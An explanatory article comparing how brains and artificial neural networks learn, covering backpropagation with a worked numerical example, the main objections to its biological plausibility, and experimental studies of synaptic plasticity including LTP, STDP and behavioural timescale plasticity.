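# How brains learn, how artificial networks learn, and the limits of comparing them

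## How artificial networks learn, and why they were compared to brains

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. The network learns when a training procedure changes those strengths. The inventors of these networks took the name and a rough initial design from the brain, where some 86 billion nerve cells influence one another through junctions that change with experience. Artificial networks now underlie almost all prominent AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, and engineers train nearly all of them with one algorithm, backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) surveyed the main families of networks in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* and found that training has hardly changed even as designs have multiplied, with the largest systems still relying on backpropagation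 or close relatives of it.

For almost as long as artificial networks have existed, people have asked whether brains learn in a similar way. Some treat the similarities as a reason to expect a great deal of artificial networks, and others treat the differences as a reason to dismiss them. Both views depend on exactly which features are alike, so it helps to begin with the parts.

### Neurons and units

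A biological neuron has branching input fibres called dendrites, a cell body, and a single output fibre called the axon. Neurons influence one another at synapses. When a signal reaches a synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical that makes a small current flow in the receiving cell. These currents spread along the dendrites and combine at the cell body. If the voltage there crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon to its synapses with other neurons. In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, the most common neurons are pyramidal cells. Several theories of learning use the fact that the dendrites of these cells form two groups, basal branches near the cell body and apical branches that reach toward the brain's surface.

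Synapses differ in strength, and their strength can change. Neuroscientists call a lasting change in the strength or number of synapses plasticity, and most regard it as the main physical basis of learning.

The artificial unit is a much simplified version of this. It receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the number that sets the strength of that connection), adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without nonlinearities, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can. The unit outputs one number, which people often interpret as a neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

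Al Mubasher and Awad describe what this simplification, the "point neuron", leaves out. A real neuron's voltage depends on its recent past. Even in the simplest standard model that includes this, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage climbs with input, leaks back toward rest, and resets after each spike. The ordinary artificial unit has no such memory. It also has no spatial structure, whereas a pyramidal cell's branches process their inputs separately and nonlinearly before anything reaches the cell body. Whittington and Bogacz, in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019), a review of models of learning in the cortex, mention a proposal that one realistic neuron may behave like a small artificial network. Comparing the number of artificial units with the number of neurons therefore tells a reader little.

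### Backpropagation, worked by hand

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous, used half the squared difference between output and target, summed over all output units and all examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a learning rate sets the size of each step.

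The calculation is easy for a unit in the output layer, because the target specifies what the unit should have done. It is harder for hidden units, the ones between input and output, because they have no targets. Working out which connections to change, and in which direction, to improve the outcome is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by passing error information from the output back through the layers.

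The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two linear units in a chain. An input of 1 passes through weight w1 = 0.5 to a hidden unit, whose output passes through weight w2 = 0.8 to the output unit. The target output is 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit's output | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Network's output | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Loss | ½ × (0.4 − 1)² | 0.18 |
| Slope of the loss with respect to the output | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
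| Slope with respect to w2 | −0.6 × 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Slope with respect to w1 | −0.6 × 0.8 × 1 | −0.48 |

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, w2 goes up by 0.15 to 0.95 and w1 goes up by 0.24 to 0.74. The new output is 0.74 × 0.95 = 0.703, and the loss drops from 0.18 to about 0.044. A second update brings the output to about 0.934.

Most of the later argument depends on the last row of the table, where the 0.8 is w2. A change in w1 affects the output only through w2, so the right correction to w1 depends on the size and sign of w2, the weight of a different connection. With w2 at −0.8, the output would have been −0.4, and the right correction would have been to lower w1.

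We can also estimate the gradient without a backward pass. If we raise w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 and run the network again, the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.17523. Dividing the change by 0.01 gives a slope of about −0.477, close to the exact −0.48. This calculation doesn't require knowing w2. But it needs a separate trial for each weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of them, while backpropagation obtains every slope from one forward pass and one backward pass.

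The rule extends to networks with many units. A hidden unit's error term is a weighted sum of the error terms of the units it feeds, using the weights of the connections to those units, multiplied by the slope of the hidden unit's own nonlinearity. Each weight then changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error term. The sending unit's activity is available at the connection, but the error term comes from elsewhere.

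### Where the analogy came from

The comparison with brains is older than artificial networks that learn. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the neuron as an all-or-none device that fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active together, and proved that nets of such devices can carry out operations of formal logic. One small net reproduced a known illusion, in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot. Their nets could not learn, because the paper assumed that the structure of a net never changes. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems do change, and argued that any net that learns can be replaced, on paper, by a fictitious fixed net with equivalent behaviour. But they added that neither of them conceived "the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

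The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a mechanism for learning in *The Organization of Behavior* (Hebb, 1949), which aimed to connect psychology with the physiology of nerve cells. He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first more effective at firing the second. Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of synapses between neurons that are active together, is named after him. The rule is local, meaning that it uses only signals physically available at the synapse it changes. It uses no error signal, so a synapse that follows it grows stronger whether the outcome was good or bad.

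Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built on Hebb. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine" in which sensory points feed a layer of association units through random connections, and those units feed a set of responses. Reinforcement makes the outputs of active association units more effective, so the same stimulus tends to bring back the same response. Rosenblatt complained that earlier theorists had asked how a physical system of any sort might perceive or remember, rather than how the brain does. Rosenblatt (1962) still insisted that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and not an invention for recognising patterns, though he said inventors were welcome to borrow from it.

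The perceptron was limited because learning adjusted only the connections to the responses. The connections into the association units stayed fixed, so the machine could only recombine features it already had. According to *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Rosenblatt coined the term "back propagation", and Shun-ichi Amari, Paul Werbos and David Parker developed versions of the method in the following decades. The 1986 paper then showed what the method could do with hidden units.

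One of its demonstrations was a network that learned to judge whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input shows whether the row is symmetrical, so direct connections from inputs to output cannot solve the problem. The network solved it with two hidden units after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit's weights for mirror-image inputs had become equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from any symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both units off.

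Rumelhart and his colleagues trained another network on facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Each fact was a triple made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, the network completed the other four correctly. The input gave each of the 24 people a separate unit and did not indicate nationality or age. Yet after training, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Patterns of activity with which a network or a brain encodes an input are called representations, and the network had formed these on its own as it reduced its error. The result excited people who hoped to explain how brains develop useful internal categories, and it revived the analogy between networks and brains.

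Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged in their closing paragraph that the procedure in its current form is "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and suggested looking for more plausible ways to perform gradient descent.

### The standard objections

Neuroscientists quickly agreed with the concession. The best-known early statement came from Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA and later studied the brain. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) wrote that the new algorithms seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain, but he found most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". People still repeat his verdict that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", which Quanta Magazine quotes in *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*.

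*Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (Bengio, Lee and colleagues, 2015) lists six difficulties with the idea that brains learn by backpropagation, and most later reviews give much the same ones.

**Weight transport.** Backpropagation needs a copy of each forward weight in the backward pass, as the 0.8 in the worked example shows. A synapse mostly carries signals one way, so a brain that ran the algorithm would need a second set of connections going back, with strengths that match the first set and keep matching as learning proceeds. The neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg had raised this problem before Crick wrote, and *Learning Without Feedback* credits him for it. Whittington and Bogacz point out that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would produce, but they are not always present, and those that exist need not have the right strength.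 The Stanford neuroscientist Daniel Yamins told Quanta Magazine that a neuron has access to its own synaptic weights but not to those of another neuron. The need for matching weights long looked like the fatal objection, until Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found that even random backward weights can carry useful errors.

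**Backpropagation needs a separate backward phase.** The algorithm runs forward, then backward, and only then changes the weights. Each unit must hold on to its forward activity until the error arrives, because the weight change is computed by multiplying the two. Bengio and colleagues note that a brain doing this would need precise clocking to alternate between the phases. Unlike the forward computation, the backward one is linear, and it requires the exact slope of each unit's nonlinearity at the point where the unit was operating. Nobody has found a cortex-wide switch between acting and learning modes, and an animal can hardly stop perceiving while its errors travel back.

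**Signed errors.** In the example, the slope at the output was −0.6. With a target of 0, it would have been +0.4. Backward signals must therefore be able to be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. A drop below some resting rate could represent a negative number, though many cortical neurons fire so rarely that their rate cannot drop much. Error signals in the algorithm also change the weights without changing the units' activity, whereas feedback connections in the brain do change the activity of the cells they reach.

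**Spikes in place of smooth numbers.** Learning by gradients requires functions with usable slopes, but a neuron either spikes or doesn't. The slope of its output with respect to its input is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. Engineers have made more progress on this problem than on the others, and now routinely train spiking networks by using a smooth substitute for the missing slope.

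**No obvious source of targets.** Whittington and Bogacz use the example of a child learning to name letters, who says the wrong name and is corrected by a parent. The mistake may come from synapses in visual areas, in speech areas, or in the areas between, and all of them may need to change. The parent can correct the word but can't specify what each neuron that moves the tongue should have done, and the Dutch neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that the brain contains no teacher that does so either. This objection is weaker for networks that learn to reconstruct or predict their own input, because the data provide the targets. A brain that predicts its next sensation would have targets in the same way.

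The list makes a strong case that the cortex does not execute the 1986 procedure step by step, which hardly anyone now claims it does, but a much weaker case that the cortex uses no related procedure. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) accept that implausibility is a long-standing objection but still pursue the hypothesis that brains use some form of backpropagation. They give two reasons. Researchers have recorded neurons that respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and no other known method trains networks of many areas as well. The second reason is about engineering, and it bears on the brain only if evolution faced the same problem and found a similar solution.

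### Three levels of comparison

Much of the confusion in these disputes goes away once people say what they are comparing. They can compare a brain and an artificial network by the goal of learning (what the changes achieve, such as a smaller error on some task), the algorithm (the steps that determine which changes to make), or the physical mechanism (the molecules, cells or transistors that carry out the steps). The neuroscientist David Marr popularized a similar three-way division around 1980.

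Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. In the two-weight example, backpropagation and nudging each weight have the same goal and reach nearly the same numbers, but they use different algorithms. The same backpropagation program can run on two different chips, which then share an algorithm but differ in mechanism. A brain might reduce its errors by following something close to a gradient. It would then share an artificial network's goal and perhaps part of its algorithm, even if its synapses work nothing like numbers in a computer's memory.

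The objections also belong to different levels. The objection that neurons spike concerns the mechanism. The objections about weight transport and the separate backward phase are that the brain's mechanism could not run a particular algorithm, so a modified algorithm may avoid them. The lack of targets is a problem about the goal, and would remain even if cortical wiring were perfectly symmetrical. Showing that brains do not use backpropagation would not by itself show that artificial networks do not really learn, because the first claim is about the algorithm and the second is about the goal.

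Supporters of the analogy make the opposite mistake. Whittington and Bogacz report that artificial networks trained to classify images or to navigate develop units that respond much as neurons do in the corresponding brain areas, and they take this to suggest that the brain may use analogous algorithms. That may be true, but two different algorithms with the same goal and similar data could well develop similar representations. The resemblance would then be evidence about the goal and the data, but little evidence about the algorithm.

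## Experiments on single synapses in dishes and brain slices

Neuroscientists can drive the neurons on both sides of a synapse with known patterns of activity and measure how the synapse's strength changes. This is a more direct way to study the brain's algorithm than comparing representations. If brains follow something like a gradient, the rule relating activity to changes in strength should show some sign of it. Neuroscientists have studied this rule for more than fifty years, mostly in small pieces of rodent brain kept alive in a dish.

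### Long-term potentiation

The work began in whole animals. Terje Lømo, a researcher in Oslo, reported in a 1966 abstract that repeated stimulation could make a pathway in the hippocampus more effective for a long time afterwards. Mammals need the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, to form many kinds of memory. Bliss and Lømo (1973) gave the first detailed account in *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area*. They anaesthetised rabbits, stimulated a bundle of fibres that enters the hippocampus, and recorded from the cells that receive those fibres. They measured a baseline response to single test pulses, then applied one or more trains of pulses, at 10 to 20 a second for 10 to 15 seconds or at 100 a second for 3 to 4 seconds, and tested with single pulses again. In 15 of 18 rabbits, the response to a test pulse stayed stronger for between 30 minutes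 and 10 hours.

Neuroscientists call this lasting strengthening long-term potentiation, or LTP, and the lasting weakening long-term depression, or LTD. The original results were less consistent than textbook accounts suggest. Bliss and Lømo measured the size of the voltage change in the receiving cells, the size of the cells' combined spike, and how soon that spike arrived. All three measures improved together in only 29 percent of the experiments. They suspected two separate mechanisms, one that strengthened the synapses and another that made the receiving cells easier to excite. In *Pursuing Synaptic Plasticity From Cortex to LTP in the Hippocampus*, Bliss (2024) recalls that he had trouble repeating the result in English rabbits, failed at first to get it in slices, and then dropped the subject for a few years.

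Slices later became the standard preparation. A researcher cuts the hippocampus into sheets about a third of a millimetre thick and keeps them in an oxygenated salt solution. Axons from region CA3 run across the sheet to the pyramidal cells of region CA1, so one electrode can stimulate the axons while a fine glass pipette records from a single CA1 cell or injects current into it. The researcher can also add a drug to the solution and see which step of the process fails.

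### The NMDA receptor and what follows it

At these synapses the sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to two kinds of receptor on the receiving cell. AMPA receptors open at once and carry most of the synapse's normal current. NMDA receptors have a channel that a magnesium ion blocks at the cell's resting voltage. The ion leaves only when the receiving cell's voltage has already risen, because other inputs have excited the cell or because it has just fired. An NMDA receptor therefore passes much current only if the sending cell has released glutamate while the receiving cell is active. Neuroscientists call it a coincidence detector for this reason, and it has the property that Hebb's 1949 proposal requires.

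Researchers used drugs to separate the stages of LTP, according to a short history of the field in *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024). Blocking NMDA receptors before stimulation prevents LTP but leaves ordinary transmission intact, while blocking them afterwards does not affect LTP that has already developed. Blocking the production of new proteins still allows synapses to strengthen, but the strengthening does not last.

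The NMDA channel matters because it lets calcium into the cell. Calcium binds to a small protein called calmodulin, which activates CaMKII (calcium/calmodulin-dependent protein kinase II), an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. The synapse ends up with more AMPA receptors, so the same amount of glutamate produces a larger current. Some synapses begin with NMDA receptors but no working AMPA receptors, so they pass almost no current until LTP adds working AMPA receptors.

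For decades researchers argued over whether the sending side changes as well, by releasing more glutamate. By 2013 most seemed to accept that either side can change, depending on how the experimenter induces the LTP. Which side changes matters for the comparison with artificial networks, which store the strength of a connection as one number. Abraham and colleagues describe a simulation by Savtchenko and Rusakov that raised the receiving side's response and the chance of release by equal proportions. The stronger response had by far the larger effect on how much a single cell fired, while the higher chance of release did more to synchronise the network.

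LTP can also last long enough to be a reasonable candidate for storing memories. Researchers have followed it in rats for as long as a year.

### Calcium levels and a sliding threshold

Calcium seems to control weakening as well as strengthening. John Lisman, a neuroscientist, proposed in 1989 that the direction of change depends on how much calcium enters the receiving side of the synapse. Moldwin, Azran and Segev (2025), in *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, write the idea with a threshold for depression, θD, and a higher one for potentiation, θP:

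- if calcium stays below θD, the weight does not change;
- if calcium lies between θD and θP, the weight falls;
- if calcium rises above θP, the weight grows.

The proposed reason is that moderate calcium mainly acts through phosphatases, enzymes that remove phosphate groups, while high calcium acts through kinases such as CaMKII, which add them.

A real synapse cannot grow without limit, so the model moves the weight a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to a ceiling or a floor. In one illustrative version, each time step with high calcium moves the weight 25 percent of the way to 1, and each step with moderate calcium moves it 15 percent of the way to 0. In high calcium, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.625 and then to about 0.72, while a weight of 0.9 gains only 0.025 in its first step.

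The calcium account is well supported in the hippocampus and cortex, but it allows for different learning rules. Moldwin, Azran and Segev (2025), in *The calcitron*, build a model neuron in which calcium enters a synapse through its NMDA receptors and through channels that open across the dendrites when the cell fires. Suppose the synapse weakens when calcium exceeds θD = 1 and strengthens when it exceeds θP = 1.5. If activity in the sending cell and a spike in the receiving cell each bring in 0.8 units, neither changes the synapse alone, but together they bring in 1.6 and strengthen it, which is Hebb's rule. If each brings in 0.6 instead, the total is 1.2 and joint activity weakens the synapse, which is the reverse of Hebb's rule. With a further source of calcium controlled by an outside supervisor, the same model neuron can carry out Rosenblatt's perceptron learning. In Purkinje cells,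 the large output neurons of the cerebellum, the two thresholds appear to be reversed, so that moderate calcium strengthens synapses and high calcium weakens them.

Knowing that calcium sets the change in a synapse's strength tells us that synapses could carry out many simple algorithms, but not which one a brain area runs.

Hebb's rule also has a stability problem. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again, and so on. In 1982 Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed a remedy while trying to explain how neurons in the visual cortex come to prefer particular stimuli. Their rule, which now carries their initials, BCM, is usually written as:

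Δw = η · x · y · (y − θ), where θ is the recent average of y²

Here x is the sending neuron's activity, y is the receiving neuron's activity, η is the learning rate, and Δw is the change in the weight. The synapse strengthens when y is above θ and weakens when y is above zero but below θ. Suppose a neuron has been firing at 1 (in arbitrary units), so that θ is also 1. If an active input pushes the neuron to 2, that input's weight changes by an amount proportional to 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. If the neuron keeps firing at 2, θ climbs to 4, and the same input now gives 2 × (2 − 4) = −4. The threshold rises faster than the activity, so the synapse weakens instead of growing without limit.

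In 1992, Serena Dudek and Mark Bear tested the prediction about weakening by giving 900 pulses to the axons that run from CA3 to CA1 in rat hippocampal slices. The synapses weakened at 1 to 3 pulses a second, showed no lasting change at 10, and usually strengthened at 50. Later work also supported the idea that the threshold moves. Abraham and colleagues report that how readily a given protocol produces LTP or LTD depends strongly on the synapses' earlier activity, a dependence researchers call metaplasticity.

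BCM is a local rule, since x, y and the neuron's recent history are all available at the synapse. But the formula has no error term. A BCM neuron can become selective for a common pattern in its input without any information about whether responding to that pattern helped.

### Spike timing

Dudek and Bear varied the rate of spikes, and in the 1990s several laboratories found that the order of individual spikes matters too, an effect now called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. Bi and Poo mapped it in detail in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (1998). They grew neurons from the hippocampus of rat embryos in a dish for 8 to 14 days and recorded from connected pairs. They made the sending neuron fire once a second for one minute, with a spike in the receiving neuron a few milliseconds before or after each of its spikes.

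When the receiving neuron fired within about 20 milliseconds after the input arrived, the synapse strengthened by an average of 48 percent across 14 connections. When the neuron fired before the input arrived, the synapse weakened by an average of 18 percent across 12 connections. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors prevented both changes. Strengthening happened mainly at synapses that were initially weak, much as in the model with a ceiling, and synapses onto inhibitory neurons did not change.

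Bi and Wang (2002), in *Temporal asymmetry in spike timing-dependent synaptic plasticity*, give the curves that fit these data. If Δt is the time in milliseconds from the input to the receiving neuron's spike, the fractional change after 60 pairings is:

- Δw = 0.86 · e^(−Δt/19) when the receiving neuron fires after the input;
- Δw = −0.25 · e^(−|Δt|/34) when it fires before the input.

A spike 5 milliseconds after the input thus gives a gain of about 66 percent, one 20 milliseconds after gives 30 percent, and one 100 milliseconds after gives less than half of one percent. A spike 5 milliseconds before the input gives a loss of about 22 percent.

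The curve appealed to theorists because it made Hebb's idea more precise: a synapse strengthens only when the sending neuron could have helped cause the receiving neuron's spike. It was also easy to use in computer models, which needed only spike times. Many models assumed that each pair of spikes changes the synapse by the amount the curve gives, and that these changes add up.

Bi and Wang tested that assumption with three spikes instead of two, spaced 10 milliseconds apart. The formula predicts a gain of 51 percent for a pair in the favourable order and a loss of 19 percent for a pair in the unfavourable order, so a triplet containing one of each should give a gain of about 32 percent. When the receiving neuron fired both before and after the input, the synapse gained 31.5 percent, close to the prediction. When the input came both before and after the receiving neuron's spike, the gain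 was 1.2 percent, indistinguishable from zero. Other laboratories found different rules for combining pairs. In one layer of the rat visual cortex the strengthening pair seemed to outweigh the weakening one, while in another layer the earlier pair suppressed the effect of later ones.

The STDP window differs between synapses. On one pathway in the rat's sensory cortex, the weakening side extends beyond 100 milliseconds, and in a cerebellum-like structure in electric fish, the strengthening and weakening sides are reversed. Using the 1998 curve for every synapse in a model therefore contradicts experimental evidence.

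A more serious objection is that Bi and Poo kept their neurons in a salt solution with 3 millimolar calcium, at least twice the concentration in the fluid around neurons in a living brain. In *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels* (2020), Yanis Inglebert, Dominique Debanne and colleagues repeated the pairing experiment in hippocampal slices at more realistic levels. Single pairs of spikes produced no change in synaptic strength at 1.3 or 1.5 millimolar, and only weakening at 1.8. The familiar curve returned when the receiving neuron fired bursts, or when the neurons fired fast enough.

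Pairs of spikes delivered a second apart are also unlike most activity in a working brain. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the simple timing rule does not carry over to realistic firing, and that denser spike trains produce a pattern like BCM's, in which the overall level of activity determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. If both neurons fire 50 times a second, spikes in each are 20 milliseconds apart, so almost every input spike has a receiving-neuron spike shortly before it and another shortly after, and the order becomes unclear. O'Reilly has a rival theory to defend, but the calcium experiments also support this conclusion. STDP is real, but it depends on conditions, which makes it a poor candidate for a universal law of learning.

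### Testing for a change in activity

BCM compares a neuron's activity with a slow average of its past activity. A synapse might instead respond to whether activity rises or falls within a fraction of a second. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* because some theories of learning treat such a rise or fall as an error signal. In these theories, early activity reflects a prediction and later activity reflects the actual outcome.

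The researchers used hippocampal slices from mice 16 to 18 days old, and removed CA3 so that only its severed axons remained. They stimulated these axons while injecting current into one CA1 cell. Each stimulus had two halves of 100 milliseconds. In each half, the axons received either 25 pulses a second while the CA1 cell received a low current, or 50 pulses a second while it received a high current, which gave four combinations across the two halves. The researchers repeated the stimulus ten times with gaps of 400 milliseconds, so the treatment took about six seconds. They then followed the cell's response to single test pulses for up to 45 minutes.

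The table compares the results with the predictions of two rules, with low activity set to 1 and high activity to 2. A simple Hebbian rule multiplies the sending and receiving activity (x · y), and the table gives the average of this product over the two halves. The rule that Jang and colleagues were testing subtracts the product in the first half from the product in the second.

| Pulses per second, first half then second | Cells | Response after 30–35 minutes (1 = unchanged) | Simple Hebbian rule | Difference rule |
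|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 then 50 | 12 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 2.5 | +3 |
| 50 then 25 | 18 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 2.5 | −3 |
| 25 throughout | 12 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 throughout | 11 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 4 | 0 |

A simple Hebbian rule does not explain these results. It gives the same value for the rising and falling patterns, because they contain the same activity in a different order, but one strengthened the synapses and the other weakened them. It also gives its largest value for steady activity at 50 pulses a second, which produced no reliable change. BCM with its usual slow threshold has similar problems. The experiment is therefore evidence against rules that respond only to the total amount of activity, and it favours rules that are sensitive to the order of activity.

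Judging by the reported averages and standard errors, the difference between rising and falling activity is almost four times its uncertainty, which is convincing for a sample of this size. The difference between rising and steady high activity is about twice its uncertainty, and the difference between rising and steady low activity is only about 1.4 times. "No net change" in the steady cases means a small average gain that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A larger sample might show some ordinary Hebbian strengthening there.

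The receiving cells may also not have been equally active during the rising and falling patterns. Jang and colleagues chose the currents to make each cell fire at roughly the same rate as its inputs, but the cells often fired less than intended. They think the voltage matters more than the spikes, which may be right. The sending and receiving activity always changed together, so the experiment cannot show whether a change in only one would be enough.

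In older experiments, Dudek and Bear usually got strengthening from steady stimulation at 50 pulses a second, and Bliss and Lømo got it from steady trains at 100. Those trains were far longer than Jang's 200-millisecond bursts, so the results do not contradict each other outright. But if the learning rule is based purely on differences, there needs to be some explanation of why long steady trains strengthen synapses so well.

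Jang and colleagues suggest a mechanism that uses familiar molecules. Calcium drives two competing enzymes, CaMKII, which favours strengthening, and DAPK1, which favours weakening. If CaMKII responds faster, it will mostly reflect the second half of the stimulus while DAPK1 still reflects the first, so their competition will in effect subtract the first half from the second. Nobody has yet shown that the enzymes have the right speeds in this preparation. Since the experiment came out in June 2026, no one else appears to have repeated it or published a detailed criticism. Independent replication would be especially valuable because O'Reilly, one of the four researchers behind the experiment, has worked on the theory since the 1990s and now cites the result as direct support for it.

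### What a slice leaves out

In all of these experiments the researcher chooses the activity, which makes cause and effect unusually clear. When a drug blocks one receptor and LTP disappears, we learn that LTP at that synapse needs the receptor. But the experiments don't show whether the pattern of activity that changes the synapse ever occurs while an animal learns. Bliss and Lømo made this point in 1973, noting that they had stimulated a whole population of fibres in synchrony and that the normal pattern of activity in those fibres was unknown.

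A slice is also cut off from the rest of the brain, so it no longer receives the chemicals, such as dopamine, that other regions naturally release and that can alter plasticity. Jang's slices sat in 2 millimolar calcium, a lower concentration than Bi and Poo used but still above the range in which single spike pairs had no effect.

It is even harder to tell from a dish what a synaptic change is for, because a slice has no task and so no outcome for the change to improve. In Jang's experiment, "prediction" and "outcome" are names for the first and second halves of an electrical stimulus, and the CA1 cell was not predicting anything. The finding that a synapse can subtract earlier activity from later activity makes certain theories of error correction more plausible, but this kind of experiment cannot show whether the cortex arranges its activity so that the subtraction yields an error.

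Timescale is another problem. According to Regele-Blasco and Palmer (2024), in *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, most of what we know about plasticity comes from slices, and the rules found there work over milliseconds, while animals act and learn over seconds and minutes. Kampa and Maffei (2026), in *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, still call Hebbian mechanisms, including STDP, the reference framework for associative learning, but they think STDP's short windows are hard to reconcile with behaviour. A possible answer, they suggest, is behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, in which one long electrical event in a neuron's dendrites changes synapses that were active seconds earlier or later. The mismatch already shows up in living animals. The Transmitter's *Learning in living mice defies classic synaptic plasticity rule* describes a study in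 which Hebb's rule, which had held up in slice cultures, did not explain how hippocampal connections changed as mice learned their way around a virtual environment.

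## Recordings of synapses while animals learn

Jeffrey Magee's laboratory, then at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, found behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP), the candidate answer to the timescale problem, while measuring the voltage of single neurons in the hippocampus of running mice.

The neurons were pyramidal cells in CA1, the region that researchers had studied in brain slices for decades. Some of these cells, called place cells, fire only while a mouse passes through one stretch of a track, called the cell's place field. In any one environment, about 20 to 40 percent of CA1 pyramidal cells have place fields and around half stay silent, according to *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (Heredi, Olah and colleagues, 2025). Place fields suit the study of learning because a researcher can see the lap on which one appears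 and estimate from the mouse's position which inputs were active at that moment.

### How a silent cell acquires a place field

In a typical experiment, a mouse with its head held still runs on a circular treadmill, about 185 centimetres around, for a water reward. Cues on the belt mark its position, and a glass pipette records the voltage inside one CA1 cell. The event to watch for is a plateau potential, a calcium-driven rise in voltage that spreads through many of the cell's dendrites. It lasts at least 50 milliseconds, whereas an ordinary spike is over in one or two. The cell body fires a burst of spikes on top of it. A place field then forms in these steps:

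1. As the mouse runs, cells in region CA3 fire one after another, because they have place fields of their own. Their synapses onto the CA1 cell are weak, so the CA1 cell stays silent.
2. Each synapse that was active carries an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that lets a later signal change it. The trace fades over a second or more.
3. A plateau potential occurs in the CA1 cell. This usually happens when input from CA3 coincides with input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area whose axons reach the far ends of the apical dendrites. The researcher can also force a plateau by injecting current for 300 milliseconds.
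4. The plateau leaves a signal of its own throughout the dendrites, which fades more quickly than the traces do. Synapses change where the two signals overlap, so those active in the seconds before or after the plateau become stronger.
5. On the next lap the CA3 cells fire in the same order. The CA1 cell's voltage now climbs as the mouse approaches the spot, and the cell fires there, usually a little before the point where the plateau occurred.

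The electrode measures the plateau, the climbing voltage and the new place field, and researchers infer the eligibility trace and the fading plateau signal from those measurements.

The first evidence came in 2015. In their review *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, Madar, Milstein and colleagues (2025) recount that plateaus sometimes occurred spontaneously in silent cells, and a place field always appeared on the following laps. Magee's group then forced plateaus at one spot for a few laps and got place fields near that spot. Fast trains of ordinary spikes without a plateau did not produce place fields. The cell's output was therefore not enough to cause the change, although Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when it helps produce that output.

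### Measuring the window

In 2017 the same laboratory measured how long the window is by recording from 27 CA1 cells that were silent at first. In seven cells, plateaus occurred naturally on an average of 1.4 laps before a place field formed. In the other 20, the researchers induced plateaus on about five laps. Afterwards, the cells' voltage began to rise on average 3.8 seconds before the mouse reached the place where the plateau had occurred. During the laps that produced this change, the cells had fired almost no spikes along that part of the track, and their voltage had hardly changed there.

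Running speed provided a test of how long the window lasts. If it lasts three seconds, a mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers 60 centimetres in that time, and 120 centimetres at twice the speed, so faster running should produce a wider place field. If it lasts 20 milliseconds, the distances are 0.4 and 0.8 centimetres, and speed should make no visible difference. The field was wider when the mouse had run faster during the laps with plateaus, by an amount that implied a window of seconds. Once a field existed, its width was about the same on slow laps (125 centimetres) and fast ones (127 centimetres). Because speed mattered only while the synapses were changing, the result is hard to explain by some effect of running on how cells fire.

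The group then looked for the same rule in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated axons from CA3 ten times in a second, and forced a plateau in the receiving cell up to 3.25 seconds later or 2.25 seconds earlier. They did this only five times per cell, 15 seconds apart. When stimulation and plateau coincided, the synapses became about three times as strong on average, though in only four cells. The effect decayed with a time constant of 1.31 seconds for inputs before the plateau and 0.69 seconds for inputs after it. At those rates, an input one second before the plateau gets 47 percent of the maximum strengthening, and an input one second after it gets 23 percent. For inputs that come first, the corresponding constant in the STDP curve fitted to Bi and Poo's measurements is 19 milliseconds, about 70 times shorter.

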